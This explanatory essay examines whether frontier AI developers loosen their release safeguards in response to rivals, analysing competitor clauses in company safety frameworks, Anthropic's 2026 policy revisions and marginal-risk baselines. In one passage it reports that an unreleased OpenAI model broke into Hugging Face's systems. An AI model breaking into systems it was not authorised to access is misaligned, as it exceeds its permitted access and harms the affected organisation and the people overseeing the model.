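# Whether AI developers follow each other toward looser release practices

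## Release decisions and the reasons to follow other developers

A frontier developer is a company that builds AI models at or near the highest level of capability, such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind or Anthropic. Before releasing a new model, such a company decides how long to test it, what protections to add and how much to tell the public. Several frontier developers say they put safety first, and several also say their strictness depends partly on their competitors. If so, one company's looser practices could lead the others to loosen theirs, even if none of them wanted a looser industry. In July 2026, a third-party review found that the leading companies had backed away from some of their safety protocols, according to Iowa Public Radio's *Left to self-police, AI companies weaken safety commitments, study finds* (2026).

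### What a developer decides

A developer makes several decisions about releasing a model, and can be strict about one and lax about another. It decides whether and when to release the model. It also decides who gets access: its own staff, a few trusted customers, everyone who signs up, or anyone in the world. A developer makes a model available to anyone by publishing its weights, the learned numbers that make the model work, and cannot take them back once they are published.

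The developer then tests the model. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a survey by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, describes company policies that call for testing during training, before deployment and after it. Many of these policies also call for drawing out the model's full ability, so that the developer does not underestimate what a determined user could get from it. The results help the developer choose safeguards, which are measures that reduce the harm a model can do, such as filters against misuse, limits on access, monitoring, and protection of the weights against theft. Finally, the developer decides what to publish, which is usually a system card, a report on the model's tests and known risks. In *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that the company's system cards often run to hundreds of pages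 and take effort that it could have spent on commercial advantage.

These choices can substitute for one another. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it had not determined whether the model's dangerous abilities had reached the level at which its own policy required stronger protections. It could have delayed the release until it knew, but it released the model with those protections in place. "Looser practice" can therefore mean a shorter test period, a wider audience, a weaker filter, or a less detailed report, and a company that loosens one of these may be tightening another.

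Since 2023 many developers have set out how they will make such decisions in safety frameworks, which are published policies on testing for dangerous capabilities and on the safeguards those capabilities require. Most set capability thresholds, which are levels of dangerous ability, such as being able to help build a biological weapon, at which the developer commits to stronger safeguards. Anthropic published the first framework in September 2023. It promised to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level, according to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a London research nonprofit. OpenAI and Google DeepMind followed with broadly similar documents. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies agreed to publish frameworks, and four more joined later. By October 2025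 thirteen organisations had published one, according to GovAI's policy brief *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025). Besides Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, they included Amazon, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia, xAI, Cohere, G42, Naver, Magic and Shanghai AI Lab. The contents vary. METR's survey, which covers all thirteen except Shanghai AI Lab, found safeguards on deployment in all twelve policies, conditions for halting deployment in nine and conditions for halting development in eight. California, New York and the European Union have since begun to require frameworks of some kind, but developers keep much of the control over how strict theirs are.

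### Norms, deference and cascades

A release norm is a shared expectation about what a developer does before and when it makes a model available. For example, publishing a system card on the day a model comes out is a release norm if customers, journalists and rival companies all expect one and would remark on its absence.

Conditional deference means following a strict release norm only while other relevant developers do, and otherwise moving toward their practice. For example, a developer might filter out questions about dangerous viruses until a competitor offers an equally capable model without such a filter, and then relax its own.

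In a cascade, each developer's change of practice makes the next developer's change more likely. Suppose one company stops giving outside testers early access, a second follows because one rival has stopped, and a third, which would have ignored a single defector, follows because two have stopped. OpenAI's *Why responsible AI development needs cooperation on safety* (2019) described this mechanism years before any company had a safety framework. One party loses trust and stops cooperating, and others then stop too. By "cooperating" OpenAI meant taking appropriate precautions while still competing. It also pointed out that trust can build in the same way, with one company's precautions encouraging another's.

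### Four reasons to follow

A company that cares about safety might follow a less careful one for at least four reasons, and these would lead to different behaviour.

One reason to follow other developers is that a company with stricter release practices loses sales and market position. Testing takes time, and filters turn away some honest customers along with the dangerous ones. OpenAI's 2019 post said that every company might prefer to compete with safe systems, but many believe they can't because someone else will get to market first. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), a modelling paper on competition between AI companies, reports that the same objection to slowing down persists inside the industry. In November 2026 Amodei disclosed that Anthropic had put off training its next model by at least six weeks. He called this delay "very substantial" in a race where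 American companies are rarely more than a few months apart (quoted in Lotz, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, 2026).

Competitive position can matter even to a company with little interest in profit. Anthropic argued in its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), the current version of its framework, that if one developer paused while others continued, those with the weakest protections would set the pace and the careful developer would lose its ability to do safety research.

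It is unclear how much developers lose by being strict. Williams and colleagues note that a reputation for safety may earn a "trust premium" with customers, partners and recruits. Amodei (2026) writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that he asks recruits to tell the companies they turned down which responsible practice drew them to Anthropic, and he says those companies then become much more interested in the practice. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* that Anthropic's shares rose about 7% when the market opened on the day Amodei announced the training delay. The rise is weak evidence that investors reward strictness, because the company had been public for only eleven days, rumours of a breakthrough in codebreaking had circulated over the weekend, and the delay affected a future model rather than one already on sale.

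If commercial cost drives developers' release decisions, they are likely to loosen their practices after losing customers or a technical lead, and in response to rivals who sell to the same buyers. They are likely to drop the measures that delay a launch or irritate customers first, and to keep those that do little commercial harm. Whether the rival's model is dangerous is likely to make little difference.

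A developer indifferent to sales could still follow others, because strictness seems to achieve little once a similar model is available. If an attacker can get the same help elsewhere, the reasoning goes, a filter on one's own model inconveniences legitimate users and stops nobody. Developers put this in terms of marginal risk, the risk a model adds to a stated baseline, such as a world in which the rival's model is already out. According to Williams and colleagues, Anthropic and OpenAI have both defended lowering their safeguards on these grounds, while none of the frameworks openly mentions competitive disadvantage. Whether total risk stays the same when a developer does this is contested.

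A developer acting on this reason would first check that the rival's model is as capable as its own and less well protected, and would then relax only the safeguards against misuse that the rival already permits. A free model from a laboratory with no customers would matter as much as one from the market leader. The developer would keep its protections against bad medical advice, because another company's carelessness does not make the developer's own users safer.

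The rival's release may also look like evidence that release is safe. A competitor with good engineers has presumably tested its model, and nothing terrible has happened since the release. Neither of the two justifications that Williams and colleagues found in the frameworks, Anthropic's and OpenAI's, relies on this reasoning, but developers can face uncertainty that could encourage it. Anthropic (2026) described a "zone of ambiguity" around biological risk when it announced the third version of its framework. Its models passed most of the tests that it could run quickly, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the same tests were too weak to show that the risk was high. A long laboratory trial was also ambiguous, and such studies take so long that stronger models are out before they finish. A developer in that position might well treat the outcome of a rival's release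 as evidence.

How much a developer should learn from a rival's release depends on how visible any harm would be. Suppose a developer thinks there is a 30% chance that releasing a type of model without filters is dangerous, and that a dangerous release would have a 50% chance of causing a noticeable incident within six months. After six months without an incident, it should lower its estimate to about 18%. If a dangerous release had only a 5% chance of causing a noticeable incident in that time, the estimate should fall only to about 29%. Safety frameworks deal mainly with rare, severe harms, for which six months without an incident is almost no evidence of safety. The rival's decision to release is also weak evidence if the rival was hurrying to market.

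Developers who reason this way can be expected to wait a while after a rival's release before following, and to give more weight to a careful rival than to a reckless one. Their published risk estimates should fall. If the rival has an incident, they should return to the stricter practice, while a developer worried about sales might resist doing so.

Finally, a company attracts less blame for a practice when its competitors do the same. A company that is alone in dropping a safeguard has to explain itself after an accident, whereas one of six companies that dropped it can point to industry practice. Companies are unlikely to write this reasoning down, so the evidence would have to come from their conduct. Following industry practice may also protect them less in court than they hope. Williams and colleagues compare the situation to that of a worker who breathes asbestos at five mines, where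 exposure at any two would have caused the disease. Each mine's owner can say that precautions at that mine alone would have changed nothing, yet some courts would hold all the owners liable. Williams and colleagues add that a developer that adopts a safeguard and later weakens it to match a competitor will struggle to argue that the harm was unforeseeable. Public anger at each company also does not always lessen when more companies share the blame. According to OpenAI's post, the nuclear industry created and paid for its own safety evaluator after the Three Mile Island accident, because a failure at one plant could damage trust in all of them.

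If developers follow each other to avoid blame, none will want to be the first to loosen its release practices. Their decisions would likely depend more on how many well-known companies have already loosened theirs than on what those companies' models can do, and their explanations would likely rely on phrases like "standard practice".

These motives would lead to different responses if, for example, a small laboratory with nothing to sell published the weights of a model that matched the best in biology, with no filters. A developer worried about sales would have little reason to react. One that thought the release had made its own biology filter pointless would relax that filter as soon as it had checked the model, and leave its other restrictions in place. One that treated the release as a safety test would wait some months to see whether it caused harm. One that feared blame would wait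 until several large companies had loosened their own practices. The motives are seldom this easy to distinguish in actual cases, because the looser developer is usually a direct competitor with a comparable model, which gives a company all four reasons to follow. The company will tend to cite the most respectable one, so its stated reason is weak evidence of its real one.

### Deference, profit and insincerity

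When a developer follows a rival toward looser practice, an onlooker cannot tell from that alone whether it was deferring, chasing profit or dropping a promise it never meant to keep. An onlooker can distinguish deference from profit-seeking by how the developer behaves while its rivals stay strict. A conditional deferrer stays strict too, while a profit-seeker loosens whenever that pays, and it may pay best when everyone else is strict, because the developer is then the only one on a faster schedule. OpenAI's 2019 post distinguishes "exposure", the harm a company suffers when others do not cooperate, from "advantage", what it gains by not cooperating itself. Exposure can lead a conditional deferrer to loosen, but a profit-seeker will also loosen to gain advantage.

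Many people expect profit to drive release decisions. One anonymous expert in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 272 specialists, predicted that market forces will likely push firms to release models even when they privately think outsized harm is probable. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025) contrasts companies' public statements about safety with their incentive to win market share, and warns of a race to the bottom "whether deliberate or not".

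Strict conduct does not settle what motivates a developer either, because strictness is sometimes profitable. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, wrote that Anthropic had tried to put "prudence over profit" and called for the whole field to slow down. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, replied that Anthropic was winning the race at the time and preparing to sell shares to the public. Bau (2026), in *Dario's weird race to the top*, had instead seen idealism winning out over money in a pause by the company that April, when revenue from its coding agents was growing fast and competition with OpenAI was fierce. Stronger evidence would be a developer giving up some of a clear lead to meet a safety standard. In its current framework, Anthropic promises something like this, and also promises to match its competitors if all of them have strong protections. A company seeking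 only profit would have little reason to keep either promise. But both depend on Anthropic having clear or strong evidence about its competitors, and the company concedes that it will often lack the information to know whether the promises apply.

The timing of a reversal should help show whether a commitment was sincere, because a company that never meant it will keep it while that is easy and drop it when it becomes restrictive, whatever its rivals are doing. In February 2026 Anthropic gave up its earlier promise to hold its own models to an acceptable level of risk regardless of what others did, and cited competition. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, asked how far this amounted to breaking promises. Some of the evidence looks bad for the company. It wrote that the situation it feared, in which a careful developer pauses while others race ahead without strong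 protections, "has not yet arisen", so it was reacting to a forecast. It also made the change before reaching the levels where it expected its old requirements to become very hard to meet alone. In its favor, Anthropic applied the stronger safeguards when it released Claude Opus 4, though it could have used its own uncertainty as an excuse not to. But it has also said that those safeguards imposed a reasonable burden, which an insincere company might have accepted for the sake of its reputation. A more ordinary explanation is also possible, that the people changed. Holden Karnofsky, who argued for the new version and considers the old strategy of specific commitments a mistake, was not at Anthropic when the company made them.

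## What developers' policies say about weaker rivals

A competitor clause is a passage in a safety framework that makes the developer's safeguards depend on what other developers do. According to Williams and colleagues, at least six of the thirteen organisations with frameworks in October 2025 had one: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon. The clauses differ in what a rival must do to trigger them, how sure the developer must be that the rival has done it, which safeguards the developer may then lower, and what it must tell the public. Anthropic has changed its clause the most, and the default in its current policy is nearly the opposite of the one in its earlier policies.

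### Anthropic's clauses of 2023 and 2024

Anthropic's first framework, from September 2023, included a narrow exception that let the company loosen its own restrictions in an "extreme emergency". Its example was "a clearly bad actor" scaling up AI so recklessly that it would probably soon cause a global catastrophe unless stopped, in a case where AI would help with the defence. Anthropic would do this only in consultation with government authorities, and would publicly set out a compelling case for it as far as possible. In this example, Anthropic would loosen its restrictions to use AI against the danger, not because its safeguards had stopped being useful.

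The second version, in October 2024, used something close to that argument. If another developer passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's capability thresholds without equivalent safeguards, and so posed a serious risk to the world, Anthropic might lower its own safeguards. Its reason was that "the incremental increase in risk attributable to us would be small". The rival no longer had to be malicious, and Anthropic could act on a forecast about the rival's next model.

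The 2024 clause covered all the safeguards that Anthropic would otherwise have required at the threshold. It set no minimum, so its wording did not oblige Anthropic to keep its safeguards stronger than its rival's, and it did not specify how sure Anthropic had to be about the rival. In return, Anthropic promised to acknowledge the overall level of risk from AI systems, including its own, and to invest significantly in persuading the US government to regulate. This is slightly weaker than a promise to announce which safeguards it had lowered. The government also had a smaller role than in 2023, when Anthropic was to consult officials before acting. In 2024, it only had to lobby them if it acted.

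Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), version 2.2, opens by calling itself "a public commitment" to hold back any model that could cause a catastrophe until safeguards keep the risk acceptable. GovAI points out that a footnote made all of the policy's commitments conditional in principle, and that Anthropic failed to correct the impression that they were binding. Karnofsky (2026), in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, partly agrees. He writes that the company had always flagged that it might drop key commitments if other developers did not adhere to similar ones, but that it was easy to get the impression Anthropic was "binding ourselves to the mast". Critics who accuse Anthropic of abandoning an unconditional promise in 2026 are therefore wrong about the text, though they have a fair complaint about how the company presented it.

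### Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon

Google DeepMind's first framework, in May 2024, had no competitor clause. The company added one in February 2025, which said that its adoption of the framework's protocols "may depend on whether such organizations across the field adopt similar protocols". This is the vaguest of the clauses. It could apply simply because other organisations lacked similar protocols, even if no rival had built anything dangerous. Google DeepMind did not say what evidence it would need or which safeguards it would keep, and it did not commit to telling anyone if it used the clause.

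Google DeepMind removed that sentence in September 2025 and replaced it with a narrower provision. The company may now adjust its recommended security levels, which concern protecting a model's weights from theft, if the model is not meaningfully more capable than publicly available models with weaker security. This makes some sense, because a thief gains little by stealing what anyone can download. Outsiders can also check this condition more easily, because it concerns models that are already public. But the company kept its broader reasoning that some safeguards lose much of their social value unless the whole field applies them, and wrote that its security recommendations would otherwise be "of limited social utility". The same reasoning could be used to justify relaxing safeguards other than security.

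Meta, Microsoft and Amazon, which all published their first frameworks in February 2025, consider other companies' models at an earlier stage, when they decide whether their own model is dangerous at all. Meta sets its thresholds by how far a model would "uniquely enable" a catastrophe, and it rates a model critical only if the catastrophe would not happen without "this particular model". Microsoft considers how much a model adds to the tools people already have, including models with published weights. Amazon considers whether a model gives material help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, or with cyberattacks, beyond what public research and existing tools provide. Its example of an existing tool is internet search, so it may not have had rival models much in mind.

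This earlier comparison makes the effect of a rival's release harder to see. Suppose Meta builds a model that could help someone plan a biological attack. The model may cross the critical threshold if no other model can do this, but it may fall below the threshold if a competitor released an equally capable one a month before. The stricter safeguards would then never have applied, so Meta would have no decision to lower them and nothing to announce. Williams and colleagues say it is unclear how Meta applies its test in practice. They compiled these four companies' wordings in October 2025, and the companies may have revised them since.

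### OpenAI's conditions

The first version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, in December 2023, had no competitor clause either. The company added one in April 2025, with more conditions than any other developer's. The framework sorts dangerous capabilities into categories, such as cybersecurity, and sets two levels, High and Critical. OpenAI does not deploy a model at the High level until it has sufficiently reduced the risks. At the Critical level, it also requires safeguards while the model is still in development.

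The clause applies when another frontier developer develops or releases a system at either level without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must "rigorously confirm" that this has happened, so the kind of forecast that was enough for Anthropic in 2024 would not be. It may then adjust its safeguards, but only in the same capability area. For example, a rival's unprotected hacking model would not allow OpenAI to relax its biology filters. OpenAI must also judge that the change does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and must publicly acknowledge the change. It must keep its own safeguards stronger than the rival's and publish information that supports this. OpenAI said it set these conditions to avoid a race to the bottom.

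The promise to stay more protective than the rival is the most important addition because it limits how far OpenAI can lower its safeguards, although that limit falls if the rival lowers its own. The weakness is that OpenAI decides for itself whether it has met the conditions. An internal group of leaders recommends which safeguards to require, management approves or rejects the recommendation, and a committee of the board oversees the process. Words like "comparable" and "meaningfully" leave them a lot of discretion, and Williams and colleagues doubt that companies have the information to make such judgements reliably. Outsiders could check whether OpenAI had announced the change and what evidence it had shared.

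This clause may not last. In August 2026 OpenAI said that it was rewriting the framework, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, traces the decision to two events inside the company. One of its unreleased models had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, and its forthcoming model Astra seemed to be approaching the Critical level for cybersecurity. Neither event involved a rival's safeguards. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* still applied the existing framework and rated Astra the company's first Critical model.

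OpenAI does not appear to have published a replacement by early December 2026, so the April 2025 clause seems to remain in force. It is unclear whether the new version will keep it. The clause matters more now than when OpenAI wrote it, because OpenAI could consider lowering the strictest safeguards it has ever required if a competitor released a model with hacking abilities equal to Astra's but weaker protections.

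### Anthropic's version 3.0

In version 3.0 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on 24 February 2026, Anthropic separated what it plans to do regardless of its competitors from what it thinks the whole industry should do to keep catastrophic risk low. It promised to argue for the industry-wide recommendations and to set an example, but wrote that it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

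A table in the policy lists the measures Anthropic will take itself and those it recommends to the industry for each capability threshold. The gap between the two widens as models become more dangerous. There is almost no gap for models that could significantly help someone with an undergraduate science degree make a known type of chemical or biological weapon. For these models, Anthropic will keep or improve the AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) protections it introduced with Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. They include classifiers that block dangerous answers, controls on which trusted users may bypass the classifiers, rewards for people who find ways around them, and security measures. Anthropic expects these protections to satisfy its recommendation to the industry.

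The gap is widest for AI that could automate or dramatically speed up the work of large, top-tier research teams. Anthropic recommends that a developer of such AI make a strong argument that using or stealing it would not make anyone, even a team backed by a leading state, significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe. The argument should also cover malicious employees, with controls that restrict even the chief executive, and show that the model is unlikely to cause a catastrophe by itself.

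Anthropic's own plan for this level is to do ambitious security research, keep central records of its critical AI development and use AI to search them for suspicious behaviour, test its models' tendencies, try to break its own safeguards, and publish reports that an outside expert has reviewed. A company could do all of this and still be unable to make the strong argument. Anthropic concedes that it "cannot unilaterally make guarantees about the safety level of AI this advanced".

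Some of the recommendations used to be requirements. GovAI's main example is protecting model weights against theft by states (Security Level 4 on a scale from the research organisation RAND), which Anthropic's earlier policy required for more advanced models. Anthropic also stopped describing the policy as a commitment not to train or deploy dangerous models without adequate safeguards, and so dropped the implied promise to pause. GovAI notes that it is now unclear whether the company would pause even if it failed to carry out its own plans.

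### The three scenarios of Appendix A

In an appendix on competitors, Anthropic promised to go beyond its own plans in three scenarios. Two concern "highly capable" models, which in version 3.0 meant models that could compress two years of AI progress at the 2018–2024 pace into one year.

In a scenario that Anthropic calls "Anthropic in the lead", the company has developed a highly capable model, or will imminently do so, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon develop one. Anthropic will then require a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, and will delay development and deployment as long as necessary to get it. Anthropic needs "clear evidence" of its lead before this promise binds it, but the promise lapses once the company no longer believes that it has a significant lead. If the argument took nine months to prepare and a competitor caught up after six, Anthropic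 would be free to go ahead without it.

The scenario "Competitors have strong safety measures" applies when Anthropic has strong evidence that all competitors that have highly capable models, or soon will, can make strong arguments that catastrophic risk is contained. Anthropic will then match or exceed their overall risk reduction, and will delay its own models until it can. The condition is demanding because it covers all these competitors. If four were careful and one was not, this scenario would not oblige Anthropic to match the four.

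"General upleveling" applies to models at any level. If Anthropic has strong evidence that a competitor has a significantly better safeguard, and could introduce it at similar or lower cost, Anthropic will make a significant effort to do at least as well, though it will not necessarily delay a model to do so. This scenario is the easiest of the three to satisfy because it requires only one competitor. It can only make Anthropic stricter.

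None of the scenarios covers lowering a safeguard because a rival is lax. That reasoning now belongs in the risk reports that Anthropic publishes every three to six months, under much stricter requirements than those in its 2024 footnote. If Anthropic judges that AI systems like its own pose a high risk across the industry, and goes ahead partly because its own marginal contribution to that risk is smaller, it must explain this in the report. It must also compare its capabilities and safeguards with those of its competitors, describe how the comparison affected the decision and what benefits it expects, and list what it did to warn the public and encourage regulation. The chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy normally approve the report. If the argument played a major role, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body with a say in choosing the directors,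 must approve it too.

### How the default changed

Under its earlier policy, Anthropic started with strict safeguards and could loosen them if its rivals were lax. Under version 3.0, as GovAI describes it, the company starts with less strict safeguards and tightens them only if its rivals do the same or if it has a clear lead. The table below shows how this applies to highly capable models. "Strict" means that Anthropic has the safeguards it considers adequate or delays the model until it does.

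| What Anthropic knows about its rivals | Versions 2.0 to 2.2 | Version 3.0 onward |
|---|---|---|
| A rival is equally advanced and has weaker safeguards | May lower its safeguards | Follows its own plan |
| All equally advanced rivals have strong safeguards | Strict | Matches or exceeds its rivals |
| No rival is close | Strict | Strict until the lead is gone |
| It cannot tell | Strict | Follows its own plan |

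The last row probably matters most, because Anthropic expects that it will often lack the information to know whether a scenario applies, and companies keep many details of their safeguards private. A developer that can't tell mostly follows its default. Before 2026, if Anthropic was unsure about its competitors, it had no grounds for using the exception and so had a reason to stay strict. Now, if it is unsure, it falls back on its own plan. It can still do more, and says it will use its best judgement when uncertain, but it has not promised to do more.

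The new policy is firmer on ASL-3. The 2024 footnote allowed Anthropic to lower any required safeguard, including ASL-3, if a rival was careless enough, but Anthropic now says it will maintain ASL-3 whatever other companies do. A lax competitor therefore gives Anthropic less justification than before for weakening its existing protections, but more for not building the expensive ones it once planned for later models.

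### Anthropic's reasons

Besides its main argument about a careful company pausing while others continue, Anthropic gave a more practical account of what had gone wrong with its old policy. It had hoped that when a model reached a capability threshold, the evidence of danger would create public agreement and persuade governments and other developers to act. It had also hoped that governments would be helping to coordinate the strictest safeguards by the time they were required. But the test results were ambiguous, for example on biological weapons, and Anthropic thought policymakers had shifted their focus to competitiveness and growth.

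This left Anthropic with requirements that it thought it might be unable to meet alone. It cited a RAND report that describes Security Level 5, a defence against the most capable state hackers, as "currently not possible" and likely to need help from the national security community. The example supports only part of the change, because Anthropic also moved Security Level 4 into its recommendations, and the quotation does not show that Level 4 is out of reach for a single company.

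Anthropic could have kept the old structure and defined the higher safety levels to be easy to meet, but it rejected this as contrary to the spirit of the policy. GovAI reports another justification for the change. The old policy gave Anthropic a reason not to admit that a model had crossed a threshold, since admitting it would bring costly safeguards or even a pause.

### GovAI's assessment

GovAI's researchers reacted rather negatively at first but became more favourable as they studied the policy. They were most concerned that Anthropic had dropped its commitment to pause, which they thought made it more likely to deploy models with unacceptable risks. Under the old policy, releasing a model without adequate safeguards would have damaged the company's reputation and might have brought in regulators. An actual pause would also have shown that Anthropic took the danger seriously. Anthropic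 will not achieve the same effect by publishing a report in which it calls the risk unacceptable and then defends the release. GovAI worried less about this than some others did, partly because it had never thought a pause likely.

GovAI also said Anthropic could have promised a minimum level of staff or spending for its safety goals, or a board vote before releasing the most capable models. It argued that if Anthropic believed only collective action would work, it should have pushed harder for regulation. Anthropic also sets its own goals and judges its own progress. In April 2026 it announced that it had achieved two of the goals on its safety roadmap. One was to launch ambitious research projects on security, which is easier than achieving the security those projects aim for. GovAI also feared that other companies would use the new policy as an excuse to weaken theirs.

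GovAI said in the policy's favour that Anthropic had not lowered any existing safeguard, that the new reports covered models used inside the company as well as public ones, and that the promise to adopt competitors' better safeguards could encourage a race to the top. Above all, it preferred honesty about constraints to promises the company would not keep. In GovAI's view, Anthropic could have kept its pause commitment and fallen behind, or kept it and then used the footnote to avoid pausing. The second option would have tempted the company to argue that its marginal risk was small when it was not. GovAI thought it better to drop the commitment openly and add new measures.

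This is a reasonable defence of the new policy, but Anthropic may still justify a release by its small marginal risk, and it would have the same commercial reasons to understate that risk. More people must now approve the argument, and the public should be able to read it. GovAI does not consider whether Anthropic could have kept its old default and replaced the loose footnote with conditions like OpenAI's. That would have kept the company strict whenever it was unsure about its rivals, though it would not have helped with safeguards that were too difficult for one company.

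### Later versions and the threshold Anthropic has now declared

Anthropic revised the policy four times between April and July 2026 without changing the three commitments in Appendix A. Version 3.1 made clear that the company remains free to pause in any circumstances. In November 2026 it did pause the general release of new advanced models so that its safety measures could keep up (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). Version 3.2 gave the Long-Term Benefit Trust the power to request outside reviews of risk reports and to approve the reviewers. Version 3.4, in effect since 8 July, was still current when Anthropic updated its policy page on 2 December.

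In that version, Anthropic kept its February statement that the situation it feared "has not yet arisen". So by Anthropic's account, at least until July, no developer had faced the problem that led Anthropic to reverse its default.

The revisions changed the meaning of "highly capable", on which two of the three scenarios depend. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), version 3.4, counts a model as highly capable if it could replace all the company's research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost. A model also qualifies if the company sees, or expects to see, AI capabilities improving at twice the previous rate, plausibly because of automated research, and the trend is likely to accelerate further. Anthropic gives the example of a year in which computing power and the efficiency of algorithms would each normally improve threefold, for a ninefold gain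 overall. At twice the rate, the gain would be about 81-fold, as much as in two normal years.

Anthropic would not count the threshold as crossed if AI tools made progress much faster than it would otherwise be, but only enough to offset a slowdown in other respects and keep the overall rate steady. The company admits that the threshold has been hard to define, which is awkward because ambiguous thresholds were one of its reasons for abandoning the old policy.

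The definition began to matter in November 2026. According to *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026), Anthropic stated in a share-offering document filed on 10 November that it had met the threshold, "based on what we expect from future models" and on its overall rate of progress. A day earlier, it had published a system card for its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2. It did not think this model had met the threshold, but called that assessment uncertain. Zinner notes that the two statements are compatible because the system card is about a single model, while the share-offering document is about where the company's research is heading.

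If Anthropic expects such a model imminently, it meets the first condition of "Anthropic in the lead", but the promise probably still does not bind it. That scenario also requires clear evidence that no competitor will soon have a comparable model, and Anthropic's chief executive has said that American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. The scenario about careful competitors requires strong evidence about the safeguards of every rival near the same level. Without either kind of evidence, Anthropic's firm commitments at this threshold are limited to its own plans.

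Anthropic also decides for itself when a model has crossed a threshold, and informed outsiders can disagree. Five days before the filing, METR published its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), after receiving extensive access to the company's private data. METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

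## Whether matching a weaker rival leaves total risk unchanged

Anthropic wrote in 2024 that lowering its safeguards after a careless rival's release would add only a small amount of risk, and OpenAI made a similar allowance in 2025. Both were relying on an argument that goes roughly like this:

1. A rival's model is available that is as capable as the developer's own and has weaker safeguards.
2. People who want to do harm can use the rival's model.
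3. If the developer's stricter safeguards turn them away, they will do the same harm with the rival's model.
4. So the stricter safeguards prevent little harm, and the developer can lower them without adding much risk.

Williams and colleagues grant that the argument is intuitive. A company might well ask why it should spend time and money on measures that don't make the world appreciably safer. The argument is clearly right in the extreme case where the rival's model is identical, free and known to everyone, because a misuse filter on a second copy then protects nobody. But the argument depends on everyone who could switch to another model doing so, and some people won't. It also covers only people who intend harm, and models can cause harm that nobody intended.

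### Marginal risk and its baselines

The argument is about marginal risk, the risk a model adds to a baseline, rather than absolute risk, the total. Marginal risk is usually easier to measure. Catastrophes are rare, so nobody has good data on how likely an AI model is to cause one, but researchers can test whether people do better at a task with the model than without it. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) recommends the marginal measure for most dangers that AI makes worse, such as cyberattacks, as opposed to dangers that AI creates. It also says developers should state the increase in absolute terms, because a 5% rise in deaths from heart attacks is far worse than a 5% rise in deaths from shark attacks.

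The result depends heavily on the baseline. In the invented example below, a new model gives an untrained person a 21% chance of completing a dangerous task.

| Baseline | Chance of success at the baseline | What the new model adds |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 4% | 17 percentage points |
| AI models of 2023 | 5% | 16 percentage points |
| The developer's own last model | 17% | 4 percentage points |
| A rival's current model | 20% | 1 percentage point |

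The new model seems to add almost nothing when measured against the rival, although people succeed about five times as often with the new model as with no AI. The workshop paper *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* calls the first two kinds of baseline "pre-AI" and the kind that includes current models "post-AI". It found that developers' policies did not consistently specify which they used.

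The Frontier Model Forum, an industry association of frontier developers, compares fixed and moving baselines for judging a model's risk in *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025). A fixed baseline is clear and consistent, but a company may struggle to keep to it alone when others proceed with weaker safeguards. It also doesn't reflect real changes in the threats, including some unrelated to AI. A moving baseline reflects those changes, but one irresponsible release shifts it for everybody, and small increases can add up. At the time, Anthropic used a fixed 2023 baseline to decide how dangerous a model was before safeguards, and took rivals into account only when deciding which safeguards to require. It still uses the best models of 2023 as an example of a baseline in its threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons.

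Developers do use rivals' models as a baseline. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) reports that a comparison with existing open-weight models contributed to OpenAI's decision to publish the weights of gpt-oss.

A developer might also count models that its rivals have not yet released, as Anthropic's 2024 clause allowed. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* had warned a few months earlier that this could let each company behave recklessly partly because it expected the others to.

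### What a developer can find out about a rival

Williams and colleagues divide the assessment into three steps. The developer has to establish that the rival's model has crossed a capability threshold, that the rival's safeguards are weaker, and that lowering its own safeguards would not meaningfully increase total risk. They note that the frameworks do not explain how companies carry out any of these steps.

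Developers can find it hard to judge the capabilities of even their own models, as Anthropic did with Claude Opus 4. Judging a rival's model is harder, because a developer may have to rely on system cards, research papers and press releases, which can be incomplete, report tests that are not comparable, or exaggerate what the model can do. Companies sometimes test each other's models, as OpenAI and Anthropic did in 2025, and more of this would help.

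Safeguards are probably harder to judge. Companies keep some of them secret for commercial or security reasons, and studying a model's answers won't show an outsider everything its developer did before release. Two companies may also get equally good protection from different techniques. Williams and colleagues add that companies seem to lack rigorous ways of evaluating even their own safeguards. OpenAI promises to "rigorously confirm" that a rival lacks comparable protections before adjusting its own. But according to a passage quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), OpenAI's internal safety group judges the baseline risk from other companies' models using "any public evidence" of their safeguards. Public evidence about a closed model will often be too limited for rigorous confirmation.

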